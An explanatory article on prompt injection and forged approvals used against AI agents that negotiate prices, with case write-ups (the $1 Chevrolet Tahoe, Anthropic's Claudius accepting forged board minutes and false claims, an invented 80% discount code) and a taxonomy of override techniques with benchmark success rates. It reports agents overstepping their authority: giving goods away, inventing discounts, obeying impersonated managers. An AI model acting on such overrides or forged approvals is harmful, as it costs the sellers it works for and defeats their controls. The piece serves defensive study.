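# Prompt injection and forged approvals against AI agents that negotiate prices with customers

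## What is a price-negotiating agent, and what can a customer try to change in it?

A price-negotiating agent is a program that discusses prices with customers for a business and can issue quotes, discounts or orders. It runs on a large language model (the kind of system behind ChatGPT), which reads text and generates a continuation. The business, or seller, writes the agent's instructions and sets a floor price, the lowest price at which the agent may sell without further approval.

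A customer who wants to go below the floor price can attack the agent in two main ways. One is prompt injection, which is text from someone without authority that makes the model act against its deployer's instructions. The other is a forged approval, which is a false claim, document, identity or record used to make it appear that someone with authority has allowed a lower price.

Companies now use such software both to sell and to buy. By 2024, online shops were using a haggling chatbot from the British startup Nibble. Fortune (2024) reported that a London software engineer first tried to make it ignore its instructions, then haggled a mattress down from £940 to £870. In India, the used-car company Spinny has a voice agent that phones owners and haggles over what Spinny will pay them, according to one owner's account in Zee News, *I sold my dad's car to an AI bot*.

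Buyers have quickly begun using agents of their own. The American company CarEdge launched an agent in July 2025 that writes to several dealers from a throwaway email address and negotiates while the customer does something else. Fortune (2025) reported over 10,000 deployments that September, and a year later Canadian Auto Dealer's *The buyer brings backup* (2026) reported more than 137,000 negotiation sessions. Both figures are CarEdge's own and unaudited. In China, the Beijing News reporter 程 (2026), in *“千问砍价”走红，有店铺发公告劝阻*, described shoppers who used Alibaba's Qwen assistant to bargain with shops' customer service. One of them got a 210-yuan iron pan for 180 yuan, and one shop posted a notice asking customers to stop. TechNode's *Alibaba prepares Qwen Go personal AI assistant for claims, bookings and shopping* (2026) reports that Alibaba is also preparing an assistant that pursues refunds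 and flight-delay compensation. A columnist in The Business Times' *When AI agents haggle, who gets stuck with the bill?* describes Meta's Muse offering to phone an internet provider to lower the bill.

When the buyer and seller both use agents, the agents can negotiate without human involvement. The AI company Anthropic tried this in December 2025. Agents running on its Claude models traded belongings for 69 employees and closed 186 deals without checking in with anyone, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic says stronger AI models cut better deals*. So "the customer" may be a person or a person's software, and the seller's agent often cannot tell which.

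### The parts

Everything else in the agent exists to feed the model or to carry out what it produces. Siu, He and colleagues (2026), in *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security*, write an agent's next action as

*a*ₜ ~ *f*( · | *p*, *Tr*ₜ₋₁, *M*ₜ)

where *f* is the model, *p* the request that started the task, *Tr* the record of what the agent has done and received so far, and *M* its stored memory, which includes the seller's instructions. The tilde means that the model draws the action from a range of possible ones, so two identical conversations can end at different prices. An action is either a message to the customer or a call to a tool, a function that does something in another system, such as issuing a quote.

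The seller's standing instructions form the system prompt, which comes before the conversation. In *LLM Rationalis?* (2025), a study of how language models bargain, the system prompt for a house seller gives an asking price of $240,000 and rules out anything below $225,000. This floor price is written as an English sentence. The model also needs the conversation history to follow the haggling from one turn to the next, so it receives the floor price and the customer's latest message together, as text.

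*Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues, 2026) describes a test system that is the clearest example of a negotiating agent's tools and price data. Each agent has six tools, which let it make an offer at a stated price, accept or reject the other side's offer, send a message, look up past high and low prices for the item, wait, or walk away. The agent reasons in a private block that the other side never sees.

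None of those six tools lets the agent contact a superior. In the test system the seller's limit is absolute, but a real sales floor usually has a manager who can approve exceptions, and an agent working there needs a way to reach them. Spinny's agent appears to have one. It told the car owner in Hindi that it would consult its senior, asked him to wait, and soon came back with a yes. We can't tell from his account whether any senior was involved, and human car dealers sometimes only pretend to consult one.

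### One honest sale

Suppose a dealer lists a used car at $20,000. The agent's floor price is $18,500. The sales manager may approve prices down to $17,000, but no lower.

A customer opens the chat on the dealer's website and offers $17,500 for a car. The program sends the model the system prompt and her message. The model calls the price lookup, which returns the listing and the sale prices of similar cars, then politely refuses and offers $19,600. She points out the worn tyres and offers $18,000. The agent comes down to $18,900. She raises her offer to $18,200, says she can pay today, and goes no higher.

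Her offer is $300 under the floor, so the agent cannot accept it alone. It calls another tool, which sends the manager the car's details, the price and the conversation. The car has gone unsold for three months, and the manager clicks "approve". The seller's system then writes an approval record, which shows that the manager approved $18,200 for this customer until Saturday. The agent reads the record and issues a quote, the customer accepts it, and the agent calls a last tool to book the order.

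The customer contributed only text and her money to this sale. The price went below the floor because a manager acted in a system she cannot write to.

### What the agent writes and what its tools do

The same model writes the agent's messages and makes its tool calls, but the two can disagree. The agent could tell the customer that the car is hers for $17,000 without calling the quote tool, and the dealer's system would still show $20,000. It could also issue a quote for $17,000 with a message that mentions no price. *The Claws in Plain Sight* (2026), a paper on agents that leak information through their tools, points out that an attack can change which tool the model selects and what values it fills in. The important value in a call to the quote tool is the price.

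Even without an attack, a price mentioned in free text can be ambiguous. It might be a binding offer, a hypothetical or a reference to the market, so Bergemann and colleagues separated formal offers from messages. They wanted to score thousands of negotiations automatically, but the same ambiguity can also cause a dispute between a customer and a dealer.

An attacker may therefore want several different things from the agent:

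- **A lower price on this sale.** This takes a tool call, or a human employee who later acts on the chat.
- **A discount code.** If it works more than once, the loss does not stop at one order. It may also not work at all: Championat's *В Великобритании покупатель обманул чат-бота ИИ в магазине и получил скидку 80%* relays a British shop owner's story of a chatbot that made up an 80% code which his shop's system did not contain. The customer placed an £8,000 order on the strength of it anyway and threatened to sue. This is the owner's own account, at second hand.
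- **A refund**, for instance of a deposit on the car that the dealer's terms make non-refundable.
- **The secret floor price.**
- **A written promise** to wave at the seller later.

A customer who learns the agent's floor price can take a larger share of the gains from a sale. Bergemann and colleagues define the seller's share of those gains as (*p* − *s*)/(*b* − *s*), where *p* is the agreed price, *s* the least the seller will take and *b* the most the buyer will pay. If the customer would pay up to $19,500 for the car, the dealer's floor is $18,500 and the agent holds out for $19,200, the dealer gets 700/1,000, or 70%. A customer who knows the floor can offer exactly $18,500 and wait, which reduces the dealer's share to zero without the agent breaking any rules. Michelle Vaccaro of Harvard Business School studied over 180,000 negotiations between agents and found that they can use prompt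 injection to extract private information from each other, according to Prothom Alo's *মানুষের মতো দর–কষাকষি করতে এআই এজেন্টকে প্রশিক্ষণ দিচ্ছে অ্যানথ্রপিক*.

A chatbot can make a costly promise even when nobody tries to trick it. In 2026, BMW Toronto's chatbot, Quinn, texted a man an offer of $27,162.79 for his 2021 BMW and booked the appointment, according to Canadian Auto Dealer's *It's okay to stub your toe* (2026). The figure was what he still owed on the car, which Quinn had apparently confused with a purchase price. An employee phoned to withdraw the offer, but the text message alone gave the customer grounds to object, and the dealership reinstated the offer after the broadcaster CBC got in touch.

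*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) treats prompt injection more as a way around authorisation than as a matter of strangely worded text, and argues that its severity grows with the authority the agent has at the moment of the attack. A car dealer risks an embarrassing transcript if its agent can only chat, but could lose a car if the agent can book orders.

### Injection, when the customer is supposed to talk

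The usual account of prompt injection divides the text a model receives into instructions, which it should follow, and data, which it should only read. An injection is then data that the model mistakes for an instruction. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) treats the attack as evidence that many AI systems do not robustly distinguish the two. The Isle of Man Cyber Security Centre gives the same explanation in its guidance and lists organisations with customer-facing chatbots among those at risk.

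Direct injection arrives in the customer's own messages. OWASP's *LLM01:2025 Prompt Injection*, an entry in the software-security foundation's list of risks, describes an attacker telling a customer support chatbot to ignore its guidelines and query private data. Indirect injection arrives in something else the agent reads, such as a document, web page or tool result. In the car sale, the customer might upload a service history for her trade-in that contains a line telling the agent to quote $17,000.

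All this works well for an agent that summarises CVs, the example in *Defending Against Prompt Injection with DataFilter* (2025). The employer's request is trusted, the CV is untrusted, and a CV should not contain instructions to the model. A price negotiation does not divide this way, because the customer has an interest in lowering the price but also makes requests the agent should respond to, such as "Would you take $18,700?" and "hold it for me until Friday". Removing every request from the customer's messages would make negotiation impossible.

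Siu and colleagues object to the usual definition on more general grounds. A website recipe that says to bake at 350°F is an instruction from an outside source, and a cooking assistant that follows it is doing its job. They therefore count an instruction as indirect injection only if it came from a source the system has not authenticated and the resulting action does not serve the authorised task. They define direct injection as a user's demand that the agent put the user's commands above the instructions of whoever built or deployed it. Their example is a customer who tells a customer service agent to disregard its orders never to reveal its pricing algorithms, though the same request from an internal auditor might be proper.

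This is much closer to what a seller needs, because it is based on authority. *On Task, Off Track* (2026) describes the ranking that model developers aim for, with system instructions first, the user's instructions second, and anything in third-party content last. The haggling customer is the user in this ranking. She has full authority over her own offer, whether to accept the agent's, and when to leave, but none over the floor price or who counts as the sales manager.

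The fit is still imperfect. Siu and colleagues class logged-out users as unauthenticated, so under a literal reading of their definition, an anonymous visitor who types an override into the dealer's chat would be an indirect attacker. *Who Is Your Agent Serving?* (2026) describes the standard indirect attack as having three parties: an innocent user, the agent, and an outsider who plants the text. But the customer with the doctored service history is both the user and the outsider, and the victim is the seller. For price negotiation, it is simpler to classify an injection by its channel, as direct if it comes in the customer's messages and indirect if it comes in anything else.

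Forged approvals are another hard case for the definition. The dealer's rules allow a sale at $17,200 if the manager approves it. An agent that receives a false approval and sells at $17,200 is following its rule as written, but it is wrong about where the approval came from. In computer security, such a program has long been called a confused deputy: it has permissions that the person asking does not have, and it uses them on that person's behalf. Here, the agent has permission to issue a quote at $17,200, a permission the customer does not have.

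### Where bargaining stops

A customer who offers $16,000 for the $20,000 car, complains about the tyres and threatens to leave is bargaining hard, not attacking the agent. Bluffing about one's own limit isn't an attack either, since buyer and seller agents both do it routinely. In a sample negotiation in *Strategic Bargaining in Multi-Buyer Markets* (2026), a seller agent whose cost is $18.75 claims that its minimum is $20. A buyer agent in *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) opens with an offer of $10 and says its budget is tight, although it has $56 to spend.

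If the dealer's agent gives in to this sort of pressure and sells at $18,000, the agent has done its job badly, but the customer has not been dishonest. Agents rarely give in this way. Bergemann and colleagues ran 15,000 negotiations among five models, all since overtaken by newer ones. When no price could suit both sides, the models playing the seller sold below their own limit in 0% (OpenAI's o3) to 2.3% (GPT-4.1) of cases.

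Suppose instead that the customer falsely says another dealer has quoted her $17,900 for the same model. The lie may have legal consequences, but the agent is free to decide how much weight to give the claim. As long as the agent keeps to its floor, the lie can cost the dealer at most $1,500 off the list price. But if the dealer's rules tell the agent to match any rival's written quote, even below the floor, a fabricated quote is enough to get the lower price, just as a forged approval would be.

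To override the rule, the customer writes that the floor price no longer applies and that the agent must now accept whatever she offers. If the model complies and nothing outside it checks the price, the agent can agree to any price, however low. A Chevrolet dealer's chatbot, for example, agreed to sell a Tahoe for one dollar.

A forged approval fakes the condition in the agent's rule and leaves the rule itself unchanged. The customer pastes in what looks like a note from the sales manager approving $17,000. An agent that accepts the note and otherwise follows its instructions will go no lower than $17,000, so the dealer can lose at most $3,000 off the list price, far less than it might lose to an override. But the manager could have approved $17,000, so the sale will look like any other exception until somebody looks for the approval record.

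## What has happened when customers tried this on real agents?

In December 2023, a ChatGPT-based chatbot on the website of Chevrolet of Watsonville, a California dealer, agreed to sell a Tahoe for one dollar. The dealer never handed over the car. Fullpath, a software company, supplied the chatbot. Its chief executive, Aharon Horwitz, estimated that several hundred dealers were using the product, according to Business Insider's *A car dealership added an AI chatbot to its site* (2023). He said shoppers mostly asked it about things like brake lights and service appointments.

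Chris White, a musician and software engineer, was looking at cars on the site when he noticed the ChatGPT label. He asked the chatbot to write him a Python script, and it did. His screenshots went viral, and other people came to see what else they could get.

One user, Colin Fraser, pretended to be a manager at the dealership and told the chatbot what deal to offer. With a little more haggling, he got a 2020 Chevrolet Trax down from $18,633 to $17,300, according to The Decoder's *People buy brand-new Chevrolets for $1 from a ChatGPT chatbot*. The chatbot also offered him a weekend at a resort, a restaurant visit with the test drive and a car cover with his initials on it. A real manager might have approved the price, which was only about 7% off, but seems less likely to have approved the resort weekend.

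Chris Bakke told the chatbot to agree with whatever the customer said and to end each reply by calling it a binding offer. He did this without using a false identity. He then offered a dollar for a 2024 Tahoe, which VentureBeat prices at $58,195 and up. The chatbot agreed and called the offer binding, repeating the sentence Bakke had given it. If the dealer had honored the deal, it would have been worth over $58,000 to Bakke, compared with the $1,333 and some extras that Fraser got on paper with his false identity.

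The dealer's team apparently added a guardrail after this. Another user got past it by posing as Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and writing the chatbot's answers for it in that role. The chatbot told the user he could have whatever he wanted for free, according to DailyAI's *Chevy dealer’s chatbot tricked into selling car for $1*. Altman has no say in what a Chevrolet dealer charges, so the false identity didn't have to belong to someone who could approve a price. The scripted answers may also have been enough without the name.

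Fullpath shut down the chatbot on that site, and DailyAI reports that the dealership honoured none of the chatbot's offers. The dealership also got some publicity it probably didn't want.

Most of the evidence is screenshots that users posted. The Autopian, a car site, warned that it could not prove they were genuine, and its writers found the chatbot largely locked down when they tried it about a day later. But Horwitz, who had access to the logs, did not dispute the screenshots. He complained only that they left out the times the chatbot had refused. The exchanges therefore probably happened, but some screenshots may not show the whole conversation.

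### Anthropic's office shop

The Watsonville chatbot could make promises, but nobody has shown that it could carry them out. Anthropic gave its own agent much more power in an experiment called Project Vend. Claudius, an agent based on Claude Sonnet 3.7, ran a small shop in the company's San Francisco office from 13 March to 17 April 2025 (dates from Inc.). The shop had a fridge, some baskets and an iPad for self-checkout. Claudius decided what to stock and what to charge, talked to customers over Slack, and could change prices at the checkout directly. Andon Labs, a company that tests AI systems, restocked the shelves and played the part of the wholesaler.

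Claudius's customers were nearly all Anthropic employees, and they immediately tried to make it misbehave. They mostly just had to ask for discounts to get them. Anthropic reports that employees talked Claudius into handing out numerous discount codes, and that many others then used those codes to lower prices it had already quoted. It also gave some items away for free, from a bag of crisps to a tungsten cube.

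Claudius also lost money without pressure from customers. It quoted prices for metal cubes without finding out what they cost, and its steepest loss came from buying a lot of cubes to sell for less than it had paid. Over the whole period, its funds fell from $1,000 to $770, according to ITC.ua.

Most of this was hard bargaining rather than an attack. Claudius did refuse orders for sensitive items and requests for instructions on making harmful substances. Anthropic guesses that the model's training as a helpful assistant made it far too willing to grant requests such as discounts. When an employee asked why it offered a 25% staff discount if 99% of its customers were staff, Claudius called this an excellent point and later announced that it would abolish discount codes, but it was offering them again within days.

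At least one employee lied about an earlier approval. Logan Graham, who leads the Anthropic team that stress-tests its models, told CBS's *60 Minutes* in November 2025 that a member of his team had tricked Claudius out of $200. The employee said that Claudius had previously committed to a discount, according to CBS News' *Why Anthropic's AI Claude tried to contact the FBI in a test*. CBS gives no transcript, and Graham did not explain whether Claudius looked for any record of the promise. The shop's full history was too long for the model to read at once, so Claudius depended on its notes. An agent that relies on notes may struggle to tell whether it forgot a promise or never made it.

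### A supervisor with the same weaknesses

CBS presents Anthropic's next step, putting an AI chief executive above Claudius, as the solution to such scams. Anthropic's own account, published a month later, is much less positive about it.

Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes a second phase with newer models, first Claude Sonnet 4.0 and then 4.5, and extra machines in San Francisco, New York and London. Claudius could now see what it had paid for each item, keep records on its customers and collect payment before ordering. Anthropic did not add any sophisticated new defences against jailbreaks (attempts to talk a model out of its rules), so the second phase is evidence about better models, tools and management, but not about filters.

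The new chief executive was another agent, named Seymour Cash. It announced that it had to approve all financial decisions and that no price could go below a 50% margin. The arrangement resembled a car dealership where the sales agent must ask the manager before going below the floor price, except that Cash ran on the same underlying model as Claudius and its 50% rule was a line in a chat message.

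After Cash arrived, the number of discounts fell by about 80% and the number of free items halved. However, refunds tripled and store credits doubled, and each of those gave up the entire revenue from an item, whereas a discount gives up only part. When Claudius asked to treat a customer leniently, Cash agreed nearly nine times in ten, though it refused over a hundred requests. Anthropic doesn't report how many of the refunds customers deserved, so we can't tell how much of the increase was due to trickery.

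The drop in discounts can't be credited entirely to Cash, because Anthropic kept changing the set-up throughout. Anthropic says that better prompts helped reduce unwise discounts and that employees had begun to tire of asking for discounts. The shop did start to make money, but Anthropic suspects that this may have happened in spite of Cash, which shared many of Claudius's blind spots.

A routine procedure helped more. When a customer asked for a new product, Claudius now had to check the price and delivery time with its research tools before answering. This tended to make its prices higher and its delivery times longer, but also more realistic.

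Cash, the new chief executive, nearly lost the job at the start. Anthropic held a vote on what to call the chief executive, and an employee named Mihir suggested "Big Dawg". A second employee claimed without evidence that their whole part of the organisation had voted for this name, and Claudius accepted the claim. When the second employee then proposed changing the name to "Big Mihir", Claudius confused naming the chief executive with choosing one and announced that Mihir had won the job. The people overseeing the experiment had to take back control and give it to Cash.

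Anthropic mentions no financial loss from this, but it is potentially worse than a fraudulent discount. The false vote count made a customer the person who approves prices. If the overseers hadn't stepped in, Mihir could perhaps have approved whatever he liked without forging anything else.

The evidence from Anthropic's vending machine is stronger than the evidence from the Chevrolet chats, because the company that ran the agent wrote the account and had the records. But Anthropic sells the model and published selected messages rather than full logs, so its explanations deserve more caution than its anecdotes. The testers were Anthropic staff who were having fun and knew they were helping to find flaws. The project continued, and by June 2026 it had grown from a vending machine into AI-run stores and cafes, according to Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s office launched an AI-run vending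 machine*.

### The Wall Street Journal's boardroom coup

In mid-November 2025, Anthropic let people outside the company try Claudius. The Wall Street Journal's *We Let AI Run Our Office Vending Machine* (2025), by the reporter Joanna Stern, describes three weeks with the agent in the newspaper's office. The machine was a cabinet with a fridge bolted to it and a touch screen for payment. It had no locks or sensors. Claudius started with $1,000. It ordered stock, haggled on Slack and set prices that went straight to the touch screen.

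The first version ran on Claude 3.7 Sonnet. While only a handful of journalists had access, it was strict and refused to order a PlayStation 5 under any conditions. Then Stern opened the Slack channel to nearly 70 colleagues. Katherine Long, an investigations reporter, spent hours and more than 140 messages convincing Claudius that it was a Soviet vending machine from 1962. Claudius eventually announced that everything would be free for two hours.

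Rob Barry, the Wall Street Journal's director of data journalism, extended the free period. He told Claudius that it was breaking a Journal rule about disclosing someone's identity in the chat, though no such rule existed, and demanded that it stop charging for goods. Claudius complied, and every price on the machine dropped to zero.

Barry lied to the agent after Long had already persuaded it to give things away. His lie looks far more efficient than her 140 messages, but we don't know whether it would have worked without them.

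Around the same time, Claudius also bought a PlayStation 5, a live fish and some wine, and ended up more than $1,000 in the red. That figure combines purchases with lost sales, and Stern does not separate them, so it doesn't show how much one false rule cost. Stern also had to approve purchases in this version, so Claudius was not solely responsible for the spending. The journalists later returned the PlayStation.

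After a week, Anthropic switched Claudius to a version running on Sonnet 4.5 and put Seymour Cash in charge. Claudius could now place individual orders of up to $80 on its own. Seymour Cash ended the free promotion, and for a while Claudius rejected requests for lower prices.

Long then returned and posted a PDF purporting to show that the business was a public-benefit corporation, a company with both a social and a commercial purpose, and that its mission included fun for the newspaper's employees. She also posted forged board minutes that named people in the Slack channel as board members. According to the minutes, the board had suspended Cash's approval authority and temporarily halted all for-profit vending.

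Claudius was not fooled, at least at first. It told Cash that the minutes appeared to be fabricated and that this looked like attempted fraud. Cash also responded sensibly. It asked for Long to have one of four named colleagues confirm the meeting on the record, and told Claudius to accept no instructions based on the minutes in the meantime and to denounce them publicly if she couldn't get that confirmation.

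The two agents discussed it further, then Cash accepted the coup and everything was free again. Stern does not report that any of the four colleagues had confirmed the meeting.

The messages that the Journal printed show that Claudius recognised the forged resolution and Cash asked for the right sort of evidence. They contradict The Decoder's *Anthropic's AI kiosk agent bought a PlayStation 5, ordered a live fish*, which says that both agents accepted the resolution "without question". But Cash's demand was just another message in the conversation, and evidently nothing kept the prices from changing before somebody provided the evidence.

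Confirmation might not have been reliable anyway, because Cash's four acceptable witnesses included Joanna, presumably the reporter writing the story, and Rob, presumably the man who had invented the compliance rule.

Anthropic and Andon Labs suggested that Claudius's context window, the text a model can take into account at one time, may have filled up with instructions, conversations and history, making it easier for Claudius to lose track of its goals and rules. This could well be part of the answer, since weeks of chat from dozens of journalists is a lot of text. It fits Cash less well, because Cash abandoned a condition it had set in the same dispute. Official-looking text and repeated argument may have been enough, even without a full context window.

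Graham also told the Journal that the model in the experiment had fewer guardrails than the ones Anthropic provides to Claude's users. The same documents might therefore have failed against a public model, but nobody in the newsroom tested that. The article is still the best available account of a forged approval working on a live agent, because it names participants, prints messages and includes a reporter's eyewitness account. However, the agent only ran a snack machine, and the machine's owner had invited the attack.

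### The British discount code

A British shop owner said his chatbot made up an 80% discount code, in an anonymous post on a Reddit legal advice forum on 6 February 2026. Nobody has publicly identified the shop or the customer, and the news reports repeat the owner's version.

The chatbot had been answering basic questions and recording order details between 6 p.m. and 9 a.m. for over six months, according to Sing Tao Headline's *AI客服传「自作主张」生成两折优惠 英国小店取消订单 恐陷入法律纠纷* (2026). The owner said the chatbot had no authority over money and that a human had to approve every discount.

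The customer spent about an hour with the chatbot. He began by supposedly testing its arithmetic, praised the results, and then brought up discounts on a hypothetical order. The chatbot made up a discount code for 25% off. Hindustan Times' *Internet mocks business owner for using AI after chatbot gives 80% discount* quotes the owner as saying that the customer then negotiated the discount up to 80%.

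The checkout rejected the code. To get around this, the customer paid a deposit on an order of over £8,000 and wrote the code in the comments, where a person would read it, according to Hinojosa in *The Bot Gave Away the Store*, a legal commentary that cites the post directly.

The owner noticed, refunded the money and cancelled the order. He said honouring it would have cost him thousands of pounds in materials alone. The customer gave him three days to change his mind and threatened to take him to the small claims court. Whether the customer sued is unknown.

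If the owner's account is accurate, the customer got the chatbot to do calculations with an imaginary discount until it treated the discount as real, without using an override message or a forged approval. But the owner was in a dispute with the customer and was asking strangers for legal help, so he had a strong reason to describe the customer as a manipulator. A transcript would settle much of this, but the owner doesn't seem to have published one.

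Honest customers can get surprising results too. After the dealer's chatbot mispriced his car, the BMW owner in Toronto pushed a little further and got the offer raised by over $800 to $28,000 without having to lie, according to Guessing Headlights' *BMW Dealership’s AI Chatbot Offered a Customer $27,000 for His Car*.

### Free trips that nobody took

Security companies have produced more dramatic results, but on agents they built themselves. The best known is the $0 holiday, described in Tenable's *Microsoft Copilot Studio Security Risk* (2025). The company's researchers built an AI travel agent with Copilot Studio, Microsoft's tool for making agents without writing code. They loaded it with invented customers and credit card details and gave it restrictive instructions. The agent could create, look up and edit reservations.

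The researchers first asked the agent what tools it had, and it refused to say. They asked again with text presented as the agent's own instructions, and it listed them all. They then requested several reservations by number and received other (fictional) customers' card details. Finally, they told the agent to change the price of a trip from $1,000 to $0, and it did.

Tenable's agent had permission to edit reservations so that customers could change their dates or the number of guests. The same permission let the agent change prices without a manager's approval, so customers didn't need to impersonate a manager. Letting customers edit prices would cause similar problems in a system without AI.

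This shows what an injection can do when an agent has too much access, but not how many real travel companies have made the same mistake. No traveller got a free trip. Tenable also sells products for securing AI systems, so it has a reason to choose a striking example.

A July 2026 demonstration, *From Recon to Free Flights* (Amit, 2026), comes closer to a forged approval. The attacker inserts fabricated tool results and agent messages into a conversation with a fictional AI travel agent. The model treats these as a record of earlier steps and books a flight that nobody has paid for.

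Some evidence also comes from live systems, though not about prices. In *Your chatbot can email people on your behalf. Who checked that?*, Heaton (2026) reports that Inti De Ceukelaire, a security researcher, earned over $50,000 in rewards for finding flaws in customer-service chatbots, some of which accepted a forged sender address as proof that he was a genuine customer.

### Why there is no success rate

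These cases don't show how often such attacks work, because people rarely publish failed attempts. Horwitz said that visitors had spent hours trying to manipulate the Watsonville chatbot and that failures far outnumbered the handful of viral successes. He was defending his own product, but Business Insider looked at some of the logs and confirmed that the chatbot had often refused. The article gives no totals, so we can't calculate a success rate even for the most famous case.

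Motor1's *We Tried To Buy A $1 Ford Bronco From AI Chatbots* describes one failed attempt. It got far less attention than the Tahoe case. Few people will share a screenshot of a chatbot declining to sell a car for a dollar.

Some reported successes may be fake. In spring 2026, posts claimed that users had got McDonald's customer-service chatbot to debug code. Fast Company's *No, McDonald's AI bot didn't go rogue* reports that a source familiar with the company's internal investigation said it had found no evidence of this and that the images were believed to be fraudulent. Chipotle had said much the same about a nearly identical story in March, adding that its bot did not use generative AI. Neither story involved prices, but an image of a chatbot agreeing to sell a car for $1 would be just as easy to fake.

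These problems make the attacks look more successful than they are, but underreporting has the opposite effect. Bakke posted his chat, Long was working on a newspaper story and Anthropic's employees were supposed to look for flaws. A customer who actually wanted a cheap car would have no reason to tell anyone, and a seller who discovered the trick might keep quiet too.

I wouldn't try to guess which bias is larger, and collecting more anecdotes won't settle it.

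 A rate needs attacks chosen in advance, run many times against the same agent, with the failures counted too.

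## How do messages that override an agent's instructions work, and how often do they succeed?

An override message is an injection that tells the agent to drop, replace or reinterpret its instructions. It can work because the seller's rules and the customer's words reach the model as a single sequence of text. The model has learned to give the seller's rules more weight, but its training doesn't guarantee that it always will.

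### One sequence of tokens

The car dealer's agent in the earlier example has a floor price of $18,500. Each time the customer writes, the dealer's program combines the system prompt, the conversation so far, any tool results and the newest message into a single document. Markers between the parts show whether each came from the seller, the customer, a tool or the model. The program then splits the document into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and feeds the whole sequence to the model.

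The model calculates a probability for every token that might come next. The program picks one, adds it to the end of the sequence and runs the model again, until the reply is complete. The probability of a whole reply is therefore a product:

*P*(*y*₁, …, *y*ₙ | *x*) = *P*(*y*₁ | *x*) × *P*(*y*₂ | *x*, *y*₁) × … × *P*(*y*ₙ | *x*, *y*₁, …, *y*ₙ₋₁)

Here *x* is the assembled document and *y*₁ to *y*ₙ are the tokens of the reply. The document contains both the floor price and the customer's demand that the agent forget it. The formula has no separate term for rules, so the agent holds out for $18,500 only if training has made a refusal the likely continuation of such a document.

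Developers train models to follow the system prompt over the user by giving them many conversations in which the two disagree and rewarding the replies that follow the system prompt. The model learns to respond to the markers that label the source of each piece of text, but it also responds to other signs of where text comes from, such as an official tone or the layout of a configuration file. A customer normally can't insert a real marker, because a well-built program strips markers out of her message, but she can still imitate the tone and layout.

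Very unlikely replies also remain possible after training. A standard language model calculates each token's probability by taking *e*ᶻ, where *z* is the token's score, and dividing it by the total for all tokens. Because *e*ᶻ is never zero, neither is the probability. Many programs discard the least likely tokens before picking one, but the model's scores determine which tokens those are. So a sentence in the system prompt can make a one-dollar sale extremely improbable without ruling it out.

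The formula also shows why a small concession can grow. Each token the model writes becomes part of the input for the next, so a reply that opens with agreement is likely to continue that way. In *How I Negotiated My Way To Being ‘Most Valuable’*, Pungas reports a similar pattern from a 2025 contest between negotiating agents, where an opposing agent that had disclosed its preferences tended to stick to them. The customer who got the Chevrolet chatbot to offer a Tahoe for a dollar had likewise got it to agree in general before naming a price.

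The success of these messages depends heavily on how the program labels the text it gives the model. Pungas found out only later that the contest software passed every negotiation message to the model as a "user" message, so an opponent's words had the label that normally marks a request the model should help with. A dealer's chat labels the customer's messages the same way, which is reasonable because the customer is the user. But if the dealer's program pastes an uploaded service history into the customer's message without marking it as a document, a hidden line in the file gets the same standing as something she typed.

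### Five families of override

*Language Model Agents Under Attack* (Zhang, 2025) sorts the override messages that customers might send into five families, which exploit different weaknesses in the learned ranking.

**Role play** gives the model a new persona or the customer a higher rank. The seller's system prompt also assigns a role, since it opens by telling the model that it is a car dealer's agent, and a second job description later in the document competes with the first. One of Zhang's scripts tells the agent that it is a headquarters administrator taking $3,000 off every car in stock. In others, which are closer to forged approvals than to overrides, the customer poses as a hotel's regional manager or a hospital's chief medical officer.

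**Obfuscation** hides the request in an encoding, in emoji, or in characters that resemble ordinary letters. It works when the model can read the hidden request but its safeguards don't recognise it. For example, a filter that searches for the word "discount" won't find it in Base64, a scheme for writing any data as letters and digits, but many models can decode Base64. The attack fails if the model decodes the request badly, so less capable models may be harder to attack this way.

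**Splitting** breaks the request into harmless-looking fragments, sometimes in several languages, and asks the model to join them and act on the result. The customer's message never states the full demand, which makes it harder to recognise for a model that has learned to refuse such demands.

A **pressure suffix** is text added to the end of an otherwise ordinary request. Zhang's definition covers urgent or restrictive wording, but the printed examples also include strings of nonsense, links and demands for a particular closing phrase. Requiring a closing phrase may work because a refusal would fit badly with the rest of the reply. Security researchers often use the term "adversarial suffix" more narrowly, for gibberish that a search algorithm has found to raise the chance of compliance, whereas Zhang's examples look handwritten.

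An **explicit override** is a message stating that the agent's earlier instructions no longer apply. In normal use, later instructions often replace earlier ones. For example, a user who asks for a formal letter and then wants it friendlier expects the model to follow the second request. The attack exploits this pattern to replace instructions that the user has no authority to change.

Real messages mix these techniques. The visitor who posed as OpenAI's chief executive on the Chevrolet site also gave the chatbot ready-made answers.

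### Zhang's customer-service benchmark

Zhang measured how often these attacks succeed with a benchmark of 100 scripts. There are ten scripts for each of ten kinds of customer service, including airlines, banks, housing and video games. Zhang ran them against five models: GPT-5, GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek v3.2. In each run, the model received a system prompt and one script and wrote one reply. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 then scored every reply from 0 to 5 for how far the agent complied with the request. A score of 4 or 5 counted as a successful attack.

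The messages succeeded about 56% of the time against the airline agent and about 28% against the hotel front desk. The rate was roughly 13% to 17% for the car dealer, the bank and an electronics retailer's hotline, and about 2% to 6% for housing, the healthcare portal and the second-hand marketplace. Each domain was tested with ten scripts and five models, so the car dealer's figure is seven or eight successes in fifty replies. The order in the middle of this list could easily change if a few replies had been judged differently.

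Zhang also estimated success by attack family, using a regression that adjusts for domain, model and judge. Splitting had the highest estimate at 0.262, compared with 0.193 for pressure suffixes. Role play and obfuscation were both at 0.123, and the explicit override was lowest at 0.102.

The last figure is hard to interpret because the paper calls the fifth family instruction manipulation in its method, prompt leakage in its results and instruction-hierarchy attacks in its appendix. Prompt leakage normally means getting a model to reveal its hidden instructions, which is a different goal from overriding them. Some scripts in the family merely appeal to the idea that the customer is always right, which is not an override either. Still, a low rate for the explicit override is unsurprising, because it is the best-known trick of the five and developers have had the most opportunity to train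 against it.

Splitting's lead may be partly an artefact of the scoring. Some of these scripts tell the agent to print the joined-up request and then carry it out, but the agent had no tools to do so, and a judge could have given credit for the printing alone. Zhang also warns that splitting often works across several turns, which a test of first replies doesn't measure.

For the models, the adjusted figures were:

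| Model | Estimated success of attacks | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek v3.2 | 0.265 | 0.209–0.317 |
| GPT-5 | 0.225 | 0.161–0.263 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.140 | 0.102–0.190 |
| GPT-4o | 0.085 | 0.057–0.123 |
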